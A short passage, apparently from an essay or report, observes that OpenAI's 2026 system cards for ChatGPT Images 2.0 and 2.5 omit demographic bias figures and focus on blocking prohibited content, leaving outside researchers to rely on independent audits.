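OpenAI's more recent reports do not show whether it has made progress. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, contain no figures on gender, race or skin tone. They mainly cover whether the systems block prohibited content such as sexual or extremist images. OpenAI may still measure demographics internally, but outsiders have to rely on independent audits such as Entezami and colleagues' study of GPT Image 2.
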